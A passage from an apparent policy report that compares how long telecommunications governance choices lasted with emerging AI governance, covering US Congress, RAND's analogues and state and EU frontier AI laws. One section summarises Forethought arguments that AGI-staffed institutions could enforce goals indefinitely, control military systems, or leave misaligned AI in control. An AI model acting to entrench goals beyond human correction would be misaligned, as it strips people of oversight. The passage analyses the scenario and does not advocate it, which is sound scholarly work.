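Five of the nine choices are still formally in force, but their practical effect varies greatly. Filing dates decide who must give way in most satellite disputes, and ICANN runs the root, but the 1988 treaty's rules on who pays now apply to very few calls.

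### Increasing returns

According to Arthur and Pierson, rules should last where people gain from following the same one and have spent money on it that they cannot recover. Three of the choices fit this well. Ship operators gained from a shared rule of open coast stations, satellite companies from priority by date, and owners of internet names from private management of those names. Each group also invested in its rule, and all three rules are still in force.

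The 1988 treaty and the telephone payment system lasted with much less help of this kind. Operators built almost nothing around the treaty, and the payment system fits Pierson's argument about authority better than Arthur's about technology.

Intelsat's interim terms and American oversight of the root are harder for the theory to explain, because both belonged to networks with strong increasing returns and both ended while the network was still growing. They seem to have been replaceable because users had built around the satellites and the root file, not around the rules about who controlled them. Ground stations worked the same way before and after the definitive agreements capped any member's vote at 40 per cent in 1973, and nobody had to change a domain name when American oversight ended in 2016. Increasing returns held the technical systems in place but did much less to protect whoever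 was in charge of them.

The theory also predicts that challenges will become rarer as a rule ages. Leaving aside conferences that governments had scheduled in advance, the opposite happened. Governments first seriously contested American oversight of the root after five years, the priority practice after 20, the power limits after 23 and telephone payments after more than a century. Governments therefore still challenged old rules, although most of the rules survived the first challenge.

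The prediction that early opponents become defenders held up better. Britain and Italy refused the ship-to-ship rule in 1906 and signed it in 1912. In 2016 Viasat criticised the satellite power limits as too weak, and it now defends them. Both changes had causes besides adaptation. The British Post Office had bought Marconi's coast stations in 1909, which removed much of Britain's reason to object, and Viasat now faces a proposal that it likes even less.

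### Critical junctures

Real alternatives existed at almost every founding. In 1997, governments debated a written plan for internet names that already had signatories, and the 1906 conference could have failed in its last week. The exception is 1865, when no rival method of sharing telegraph charges came close to adoption.

Most of the choices also took little time compared with the period that followed. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, argues that change in a critical juncture must be significant, swift and enduring. He doubts that a 23-year reorientation in Peru, which an earlier study treated as one juncture, should qualify. By his standard, ship radio and internet names had critical junctures, but the priority rule did not because it formed slowly. Yet the priority rule has outlasted every choice in the table except open coast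 stations and telephone payments, so a rule can last even if it forms slowly.

The reopenings cluster between February 1997 and July 2001, when governments concluded the WTO agreement, the FCC capped settlement rates, the United States handed internet names to ICANN, a world radio conference set the power limits and Intelsat's members privatised it. Most of these decisions, though about different institutions, drew on the same belief that companies should compete to provide communications. In Soifer's terms, that belief and the end of the Cold War were permissive conditions for several changes at once, so treating the five as independent junctures would overstate the evidence.

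Hogan also notes that policy continuity or incremental change follows most crises. The near misses in telecommunications support this. Governments tried to assign frequencies by need between 1947 and 1951, demanded an international council for the root in 2005 and proposed a review of the power limits in 2023. All three attempts had organised support and a forum where they could have succeeded, but the old arrangement survived each time.

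The way telephone payments ended is the strongest evidence against this theory. Call-back, leased lines, an American order, a trade agreement and internet calling ended them over about ten years, and no single meeting of governments decided to end them.

### National power

Krasner predicted in 1991 that new technologies would shift power and that the rules would then change to suit whoever had gained power. The FCC's order, Intelsat's privatisation, the root handover and the American satellite rules of 2026 all came later, so they test his theory on cases he could not have fitted it to.

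Early choices were reopened about ten times in these histories, and about three of those times national capability had clearly shifted first. The Second World War preceded the Atlantic City conference, Europe's own rocket preceded the break-up of Intelsat's single system, and SpaceX's constellation preceded the dispute over power limits. In the other cases, something else changed first. New states gained votes at the ITU before they had satellites. The United States had long sent the most telephone calls when it decided in 1997 to stop paying the old rates. It was still far ahead in satellites in 1969 when it negotiated away its majority in Intelsat.

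Krasner's summary attributes new arrangements to "new interests and power capabilities conferred by new technologies". If a change in interests is enough to produce a new arrangement, the FCC's order fits his theory. But the theory then predicts much less, because an observer in 1990 would have needed to know what American officials would come to want, as well as how power was distributed, to forecast the order. A second defence is that institutions can outlive the power behind them for a time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) explains in *Death of international organizations* that some realists accept this because decisions take effort and governments do not constantly reassess their interests. No one has said how long the delay may be, so this defence can account for almost any rule that survives.

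Krasner's account explains the terms of a settlement much better than its timing. Countries with satellites kept priority in the bands that they already used, and American officials ruled out an intergovernmental successor before they gave up the root. Evidence from investment treaties points the same way. More than 3,000 agreements protect foreign investors, and Thompson, Broude and Haftel, in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, found that states had renegotiated or terminated about 300 of them. Using panel data on bilateral investment treaties, Huikuri found that a weaker state's ability to renegotiate or leave depended on a change in its bargaining power relative to its partner. Many governments may have wanted different terms long before they could get them.

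Two results go against Krasner even on the terms of agreements. The open-station rule of 1906 passed although Britain had opposed it in 1903. In 2023 the United States and its partners could not get a formal review of the power limits.

### Gradual change

In five of the nine rows, governments kept an old rule and added to it. They added deadlines and reserved positions to the priority rule, and the FCC's satellite criteria now apply alongside the international limits. The 2012 Dubai treaty supplemented the 1988 one without replacing it. The Internet Governance Forum was set up alongside ICANN, and in 1906 governments gave radio records to the telegraph bureau. Repeal was much rarer, as Thelen, Streeck and Hacker would expect.

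Their account explains changes in control less well. Intelsat's new voting rules took effect on a known day in 1973, its assets passed to a company in July 2001, and NTIA's contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016. In each case a few parties had the legal power to decide, and a date or an American law forced them to use it. The average settlement rate that American companies paid also fell by about two-thirds in five years, which is too fast to count as slow erosion.

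### Which account fits best

Critical junctures explain how most of the institutions were founded, and gradual change describes most of what happened afterwards, but neither explains why early choices last. Increasing returns best explain why technical systems last, but they do not explain who controls those systems. Power explains who gets exemptions, who keeps the good frequencies and what a departing supervisor can insist on.

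Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that people stay stuck with bad arrangements they could have avoided. Ship radio and the single root fit that view better than their critics might expect, since few users would want to undo either. Telephone payments fit it less well. Callers paid far above cost for decades, governments could see a simpler method in the postal system, and the companies that would have had to adopt it gained from delay.

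### How often international organisations survive

Five cases cannot show whether long survival is unusual. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and recorded what had become of each by 2015. To qualify, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted one as dead if its members had dissolved it, its treaty had expired, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had shown no activity for ten years.

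By that definition 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had died. Their average age at death was 23, and about half died within twenty years of founding. The average understates how long organisations last because it leaves out those still operating, including eleven of the 24 founded before 1900.

The 39 per cent also includes 101 organisations whose work passed to a successor or to a larger body. Members dissolved another 58, abandoned 48 through inactivity and let four expire. These 110 organisations are about 20 per cent of all those founded. The lower figure is the better measure of how often cooperation itself stops.

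Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazard model, which compares the risk of death between groups of organisations while holding their other recorded features equal. Her coefficients imply that:

- Technical and scientific organisations had about 40 per cent less risk of dying than economic ones.
- European regional organisations had about seven times the risk of global ones.
- Ten extra members went with about 27 per cent less risk.

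The result for members may partly run the other way, as she acknowledges, because successful organisations attract members.

The death rate of organisations also varied, from 29 per cent in the 1940s to 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. The rise in the 1990s coincided with the telecommunications changes that began in 1997. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study covering 1815 to 2016, again found that outside shocks were a leading cause of death.

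The First World War provides a closer comparison. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 were casualties, including nine of the twelve European ones but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors averaged 14 members and the casualties seven. In 1914 the survivors averaged 23 years old and the casualties 22, so age alone did not protect an organisation. The ITU, which survived, had nearly every feature that went with a long life, and this has benefited its rules. If governments had given the priority rule to a European regional body, the rule might well have disappeared with that body.

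An institution can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. She classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its aims, and as a zombie if it kept operating but fell well short of them. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. She attributes the differences to the quality and independence of the staff, which depends partly on whether the headquarters is somewhere talented people want to live.

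Gray's sample excludes treaties without a secretariat, but the 1988 treaty is much like the organisations she calls zombies. Expert groups met sixteen times about it between 2017 and 2026 and agreed on almost nothing. Her figures probably overstate the danger for a body like the ITU, because economic organisations have a higher death rate than technical ones. They are still a good reason not to treat a long-lived text or a functioning office as proof that a founding choice works.

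Large organisations die less often than small ones, though *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts twenty-one major ones that have died since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, found that one departure often had no effect and several raised the risk of death, but the exit of a region's dominant state could prompt reform. The United States remains in the ITU and has only stopped relying on one ITU rule domestically. If the pattern holds for partial exits, the ITU is more likely to revise the power limits than to be weakened.

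### What distinguished the choices that lasted

Numbers became outdated fastest when they described the technology or the market of the day. Ships outgrew the wavelengths set in 1906 within about twenty years, and satellite television bypassed the 1977 orbital plan within eleven years. The American share of Intelsat's votes lasted less than nine years. The guess of 3.5 satellite systems is still in use mainly because the limits built on it mattered to few people until recently. SOS, by contrast, was an arbitrary signal and lasted 93 years, since any signal would do as long as everyone knew it.

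Principles lasted longer, partly because they required less. The ITU's principle of equitable access to orbit has stood since 1973 without displacing priority in the most valuable bands. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) makes a similar point about human rights treaties of unlimited duration, which the United States may have ratified because they were too vague to demand much change. The duty to accept every ship's messages is the best example of a principle that was both specific and lasting. It specified what companies had to do, but not how much of it or with what equipment.

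Incumbents' rights lasted when holders in many countries shared them. Dozens of governments, for example, have satellites in the priority queue. Single companies did worse. Marconi lost its right to refuse messages, and Comsat lost its permanent place as Intelsat's manager. VeriSign has kept .com, but under contracts whose terms the Commerce Department and ICANN set.

The best predictor of whether people would stop following a rule was whether they had a cheap way around it. Callers and companies avoided settlement rates by using call-back and the internet, and telephone traffic moved from Intelsat to fibre. Nobody found a comparable way around the single root, and an operator cannot escape interference by ignoring the register. However, a bypass often helped a written rule survive even as it made the rule ineffective. Because companies could make special arrangements under the 1988 treaty,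 they had no reason to campaign for its repeal.

Intelsat's renegotiation date worked because it bound the parties to hold a conference, while NTIA and ICANN could keep postponing theirs without asking anyone else.

Koremenos has studied such dates across international law, using a random sample of treaties from the United Nations' register (*The Continent of International Law*, 2009). At least two trained people coded each treaty separately. The people who judged which problems a treaty was meant to solve were not the ones who coded its provisions, so that knowing the provisions would not bias their judgement. The sample later grew to 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. According to her 2016 book of the same title, the typical agreement has a fixed term, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones.

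Using the same data, Koremenos (2005) found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states choose fixed-term agreements more often when they cannot predict how the gains will be divided or when they dislike risk, and less often when renegotiation is expensive. Her best illustration is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A short term let both sides sign. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that period. Cooperation outlasted three sets of terms, as it did at Intelsat, so a table that records only how long each text lasted will understate how long states cooperated.

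Koremenos goes further and counts the end of the coffee system as a success, because prices had stabilised and Latin American economies had diversified. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both continued and ended cooperation support it. Her evidence is much better on why governments pick fixed terms than on whether fixed terms make cooperation last.

Fixed terms also speed up negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. The telecommunications cases offer limited support for this. Intelsat's interim terms and the American arrangement for the root took two to two and a half years to negotiate, while the open-ended choices outside internet names took between three and twenty.

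By Koremenos's reasoning, the power limits of 2000 needed a fixed term more than anything else in the table, because engineers were guessing about systems that did not yet exist. But an ordinary review date might not have helped. Her earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), argues that renegotiation is less valuable when parties cannot learn from experience how an agreement is working. Governments that reviewed the limits in 2010 would have had almost no large constellations to learn from. A review triggered by the number of satellites in orbit would have suited the problem better.

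**A forum that meets regularly** helped rules last because members could adjust them. Radio conferences added deadlines for paper satellites and later for constellations, and the priority rule survived both kinds of abuse. The same procedures let defenders of existing rules block change, as they did with the power limits in 2023. Regular meetings did not help the 1988 treaty, because members disagreed about whether they wanted a treaty at all.

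In the five cases, the features with the best record of making early choices last are a technical system that users have built around, rights held by many parties in many countries, and the lack of an easy way out. A deadline matters when neither the strongest party nor its contractor can waive it.

### Limits of the comparison

Nine rows are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially when the same features tend to occur together. The priority rule, for instance, has many incumbents, no bypass and a regular forum, so its long life does not show which of these matters most. The ITU or its predecessor was also a forum for most of the disputes, and the United States was a leading party in nearly all of them, so a habit of American policy could easily be mistaken for a general law of institutions. Later negotiators had also learned from earlier ones. The Internet Society, for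 example, pointed to the split at Dubai when it opposed a new telecommunications treaty in 2026.

Another source of bias is that historians tend to write about rules that lasted or collapsed in public. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes this complaint about research that studies only long-lived organisations. Her data partly correct for it, but she recorded what happened to organisations, not to the individual rules they administer, and no comparable count exists for rules.

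The ratio of how long a choice lasted to how long it took to make depends heavily on when a historian says the choosing began. If governments spent 1850 to 1865 choosing how to share telegraph charges, the ratio is 9 to 1. If they chose during the eleven weeks of the Paris conference, it is more than 600 to 1. Taking the logarithm, as Capoccia and Kelemen do, narrows the gap to 2.2 against about 6.5.

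Hindsight affects the verdicts as well as the dates. A historian drawing up the same table in 1990 would have ranked the telephone payment system first, at 125 years, and monopolies in most countries were still committed to it. Within fifteen years, companies had largely abandoned it.

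## How far the telecommunications record applies to AI

How far the lessons of the five telecommunications cases apply to AI depends on whether governments are now making founding choices of the same kind, and on whether the differences between the two fields make such choices more or less likely to last.

### Is AI governance at a critical juncture?

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) argue that AI will be a critical juncture like the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population and made labour scarce. Lords had the power to hold wages down in eastern Europe but not in the west, so serfdom grew stronger in the east while feudalism weakened in the west. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen small differences between institutions in the same way. It affects many sectors at once and changes faster than law, a few countries hold most of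 the computing power, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

This is a good reason to expect countries to diverge, but it treats the shock as the juncture, whereas Capoccia and Kelemen judge each institution separately. They also distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, at which a slowly growing cause produces its effect. If rising AI capabilities would lead to a certain kind of regulation no matter who held office, no single decision would be critical.

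The strongest candidate is American federal law. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Several different plans are available:

- In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader to support outside evaluation of AI systems, a select committee on AI, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.
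- One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, proposed mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee of both houses, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*.
- A Republican and a Democrat in the House had already drafted a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

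The obstacles are also large. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. President Trump, who has tried to stop states from regulating AI, can veto any bill that passes. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held private meetings on AI with company leaders and their critics, but no general AI law followed. Congress could easily miss the present opportunity too.

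Binding international rules are a much weaker candidate. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider coordination on the most advanced AI nearly impossible for now. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, while China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential models and training. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change this, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety rules and the financial crisis of 2007–08 did for bank regulation.

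They add that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone, which the telecommunications record only partly supports. Governments agreed to the 1906 ship-radio rules, Intelsat and the 1997 trade agreement without a disaster prompting them. The sinking of the *Titanic* did lead to stricter rules on listening for distress calls, but governments adopted them at a conference they had already scheduled. This supports another of their findings, that crisis responses work best when they can use existing institutions.

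In other areas, existing law and private companies have already narrowed the choice. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books". Existing law can also settle new questions by accident. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people), which found that American platforms removed those reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it.

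Companies are making decisions about AI that legislators may be unable to undo. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls such early choices "foundational imprints" and gives the example of open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a trained model's numerical parameters so that anyone can run it. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access. Open release is harder to reverse because nobody can recall the copies.

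American federal law is therefore probably at a critical juncture, and a global treaty is not. Even the judgement about federal law is provisional, because nobody yet knows how long the effects will last.

### Where AI differs from telecommunications

A radio station that ignores the frequency register usually causes interference that damages its own signal as well as its neighbour's, so most governments want a common plan. But training a model in one country does not stop anyone from training one elsewhere, and a developer that ignores a safety rule may gain an advantage over those that follow it. AI can cause harm across borders, for instance through cyberattacks, but the country that causes the harm need not suffer from it. This makes international AI rules harder to agree on and easier to abandon, though lasting rules are still possible. Telephone calls did not interfere with each other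 either, and the system for sharing their revenue survived for more than a century because each monopoly could veto a change.

**Who runs the technology.** For most of the twentieth century, the governments that signed telecommunications treaties either ran the networks or licensed a monopoly to do so, and could carry out much of what they promised. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) points out that even the internet was built on protocols and research that the American government paid for, whereas a few private laboratories built the leading AI models outside any such framework. A government that signs an AI treaty must therefore first pass a law to bind its companies, which will lobby against it.

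This weakens international rules more than national ones. Companies that have paid to comply with a national law may come to defend it against rivals that have not. Governments have also controlled private pioneers before, as when they attached conditions to the licences Marconi's company needed to transmit. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and data centres.

**Speed.** METR, a research group, measures AI progress by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Nagar and Eaves cited its earlier finding that this length doubled every seven months. METR's report of November 2026 put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, in the three years for which the House draft would override state laws. Even at the older pace, it would grow about 35-fold. By comparison, the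 engineers' guess that 3.5 low-orbit satellite systems would share the same frequencies caused little trouble for about fifteen years.

Rules that contain numbers or describe particular products will therefore go out of date sooner in AI than in any of the five cases. Faster change does not by itself make repeal more likely, and legislators may leave outdated rules in force, as governments did with the 1988 telecommunications treaty.

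**National and international rules.** The five cases concern arrangements between countries, while most binding AI rules are national or, in the European Union, regional. National rules could be easier to change, because one legislature can change a law without the consent of nearly two hundred governments. But Pierson's argument for lock-in is strongest for institutions within a state, so national rules could also last longer.

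### A national test: American broadcasting licences

The history of American broadcasting suggests that a national rule can be as hard to change as an international one. The Radio Act of 1927 provided free licences of up to three years for stations that would serve the public interest, and stated that licence holders did not own their frequencies. In practice, regulators renewed almost all licences, and people who bought stations paid for the licence as well as the equipment.

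In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase criticised the system in *The Federal Communications Commission*. Regulators justified choosing licensees by saying that frequencies were scarce. Coase replied that land and labour are scarce too, and that people allocate them by price. He blamed the interference of the 1920s on the lack of enforceable rights. He proposed selling the use of frequencies to the highest bidder, and when he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked him if it was a joke.

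Congress authorised auctions 34 years later, in the budget law of 1993. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law required the FCC to create a digital mobile telephone industry from scratch. The government wanted the money, and the new industry had few established licence holders to object. The law allowed auctions only for services with paying subscribers, which excluded broadcasters. Television stations received the extra channels they needed for the change to digital free as well.

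Television stations did not give up a large block of frequencies by auction until 2017. Stations stated the price they would accept for their channels while mobile companies bid for the same frequencies. The companies paid nearly $20 billion, of which about $10 billion went to 175 stations. Stations that did not want to sell kept their licences.

Free assignment therefore shaped American television for ninety years, although a single legislature could have ended it at any time and economists described an alternative after 32 years. Legislators added a new method for newcomers and left existing holders alone, as with satellite orbits. This is only one case, and it may overstate how long AI laws will last, because a broadcasting licence was worth a lot of money to its holder, whereas most AI laws impose duties on companies. The closest AI equivalents would be a licence that limited the number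 of developers or a legal protection that only some developers had.

### The 1996 Telecommunications Act as a guide

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a popular model in the American debate because Congress passed it during a technological change. It opened almost all communications markets to competition and made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. In return, the local companies descended from AT&T could offer long-distance calls once they had opened their own markets.

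The essays in the volume edited by Mark Jamison differ on much of this, but they agree that the Act's categories soon went out of date. The Act treated local calls, long-distance calls and information services as separate businesses just as digital networks were merging them. Many firms that relied on leased networks grew quickly and then disappeared. Congress also created a special framework for telephone companies that wanted to offer television. Few used it, but the rules remain in law.

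Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, wants a new commission for AI. He notes that after earlier technological changes, Congress created agencies for railways in 1887, radio and telephones in 1934, and atomic energy in 1946. Jamison, an economist, replies that a new agency's rules would freeze a fast-changing industry. He points to mobile telephones, which the Act left largely unregulated and which became the main way Americans communicate. But mobile companies operated on frequencies that the FCC had divided up and auctioned, so regulators had a large part in designing that market. John Mayo, another contributor, warns that the Act's effects are hard to separate from those of the internet and mobile telephones, which grew at the same time.

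Brookings reaches a third conclusion, that "scale won". Competition gave way to mergers, and much of the old AT&T came back together. Brookings recommends that AI law avoid defining the technology and instead regulate how dominant companies behave, for example whether they deny rivals access to computing power. This recommendation fits the five cases, in which the duty to accept every ship's messages far outlasted the rules that contained numbers.

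Section 230, a short provision in the same Act, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It has survived for thirty years, while the detailed rules on leasing networks lost most of their importance. Hundt thinks policymakers underestimated the harm Section 230 would do. Like the free broadcasting licence, it gave many companies something valuable that they would fight to keep. If a law shielded AI developers from liability, they would probably fight to keep it too.

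### RAND's four analogues

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four other technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. The last column summarises his account of what happened.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risks | Civil and military uses | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control | What happened |
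|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states have acquired weapons, fewer than officials feared in the 1960s |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes | The US government funded it, then handed it to private bodies |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | US export controls collapsed soon after 1996 |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Scientists observed a pause in the 1970s; one broke the rules on editing embryos in 2018 |

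Vermeer considers different models for AI, depending on its risks, cost and availability. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are small, he considers the internet a better guide. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he recommends learning from genetic engineering and warns against repeating the approach to encryption.

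The most advanced models currently fit two of these descriptions at different stages. Training one takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and China have more than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, according to Nagar and Eaves. Once trained, a model is a file that people can copy. Rules about distributing models are therefore easier to bypass, as telephone charges were, than rules about chips, so the rules about chips should last longer. GovAI's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, which also draws lessons from earlier technologies, predicts that states will take more control of AI through tools such as export controls. Vermeer's encryption case is a warning about applying such tools to software.

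Encryption also shows that a rule's effects can remain in equipment after the rule ends. To satisfy the American controls, engineers built a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into some products and standards. The controls had largely ended within a few years of 1996, but security agencies were still warning about the weak option in 2015, and researchers linked it to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services. The reverse happened with the 1988 telecommunications treaty, whose text survived while the practice faded.

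Vermeer thinks agreement on norms is essential, and his cases are consistent with that. The pause on genetic research worked among a small group of scientists who agreed about the risks. In 2023, even many signatories ignored a call to pause AI development. But four cases chosen because people already cite them cannot show how often agreement lasts, and a weak consensus is easier to recognize after the rule has failed.

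### Could AI make institutions permanent?

All these comparisons assume that people will go on running institutions, and that people die, change their minds and make mistakes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could remove these sources of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They make three claims about what would then be feasible:

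1. Someone could store a detailed set of goals without any loss of information, using digital error correction and copies in many places.
2. With enough investment, an institution staffed by AI could pursue those goals faithfully until an outside force stopped it or the goals themselves told it to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military power backed such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

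Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government might use AI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, put it in charge of military and police systems, and keep copies of the original AI. If officials suspected that a later version had drifted, they could restart the original and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

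Such a system would block most of the ways telecommunications rules changed. An AI enforcing the telephone payment system of 1980 could have detected call-back and cut it off, and it would not have changed its position on competition, as American officials did. Its effect would depend on what its designers told it to preserve. An AI that enforced the satellite power limits as written would keep using the guess of 3.5 systems indefinitely, while one that enforced their purpose would recalculate the limits as constellations grew.

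MacAskill also argues that a government could make its power permanent in stages. If it secured power for 10 years, it could use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument holds only if the risk of failure shrinks as the periods lengthen. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years, but if each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be 35 per cent. If the risk of failure instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of never failing would be about 81 per cent.

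The premises are demanding. One is that developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but argue that if it stays unsolved while AI grows more capable, the likely alternative is misaligned AI in control rather than a return to ordinary politics. They also accept that an AI's values might shift as it learns, but think an institution could probably prevent this with resets, tests and majority votes among copies. They are less sure that values would stay fixed in institutions that allow open-ended philosophical inquiry, which might all converge on similar values whatever they started with.

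Another premise is that somebody has the power and the desire to lock in an institution. Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could not later change. MacAskill, however, thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and AGI would give them better tools.

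The telecommunications cases count somewhat against this. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat and its oversight of internet names when no rival could have forced it to. But both concessions were small compared with giving up military dominance, so they are weak evidence about what a government would do with AGI. AI-enforced treaties face a more immediate obstacle, because each side would have to let the other inspect its systems, and Wilkinson and colleagues identify such access as something China cannot accept.

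One general objection is that the effects of any choice fade over a long enough time. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes a century of changing treaties as proof that nothing can be permanent, but it does not show that history is about to settle. His historical example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted for more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Americans kept it partly by amending and reinterpreting it, and an AI with fixed instructions might prevent such changes.

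## AI laws and how likely their main choices are to last

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three American states passed the first laws aimed at companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York's signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators had to decide which companies to cover, what safety promises to require, what companies had to report and let outsiders check, and who would enforce the rules.

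A choice counts as lasting here if it is still law in December 2036 and still affects what the leading developers do. A rule that remains in force with no practical effect, like the telecommunications treaty of 1988, would not count. In telecommunications, the choices that lasted best were ones that users had built around, that gave rights to many parties and that were hard to abandon.

The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their wording (AGORA's database copy of *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In the EU, by contrast, a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail of the AI Act's general duties.

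| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
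| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Compute and revenue thresholds

All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Under the state laws, any company above the threshold is a frontier developer and has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

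A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $400 million a year must report incidents in all three states but needs no framework. A company that earns $50 billion a year but has never trained a model with more than 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under the state laws. EU law would cover both companies.

The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations was already in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

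Legislators considered other ways to draw the line. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute figure but much lighter duties. New York's original bill also relied on the cost of computation, but the amended law uses the revenue test instead, according to a comparison by the law firm Jones Walker.

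Compute is a practical legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been built and tested. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to weigh early estimation and outside verification when it recommends changes to the definitions.

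#### How the figures lose their meaning

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, less than half the EU's lower figure of 10²⁵. The estimate is uncertain and covers years before the state laws existed, but even at half that rate, the same result would take fewer than 10²⁵ operations within five years.

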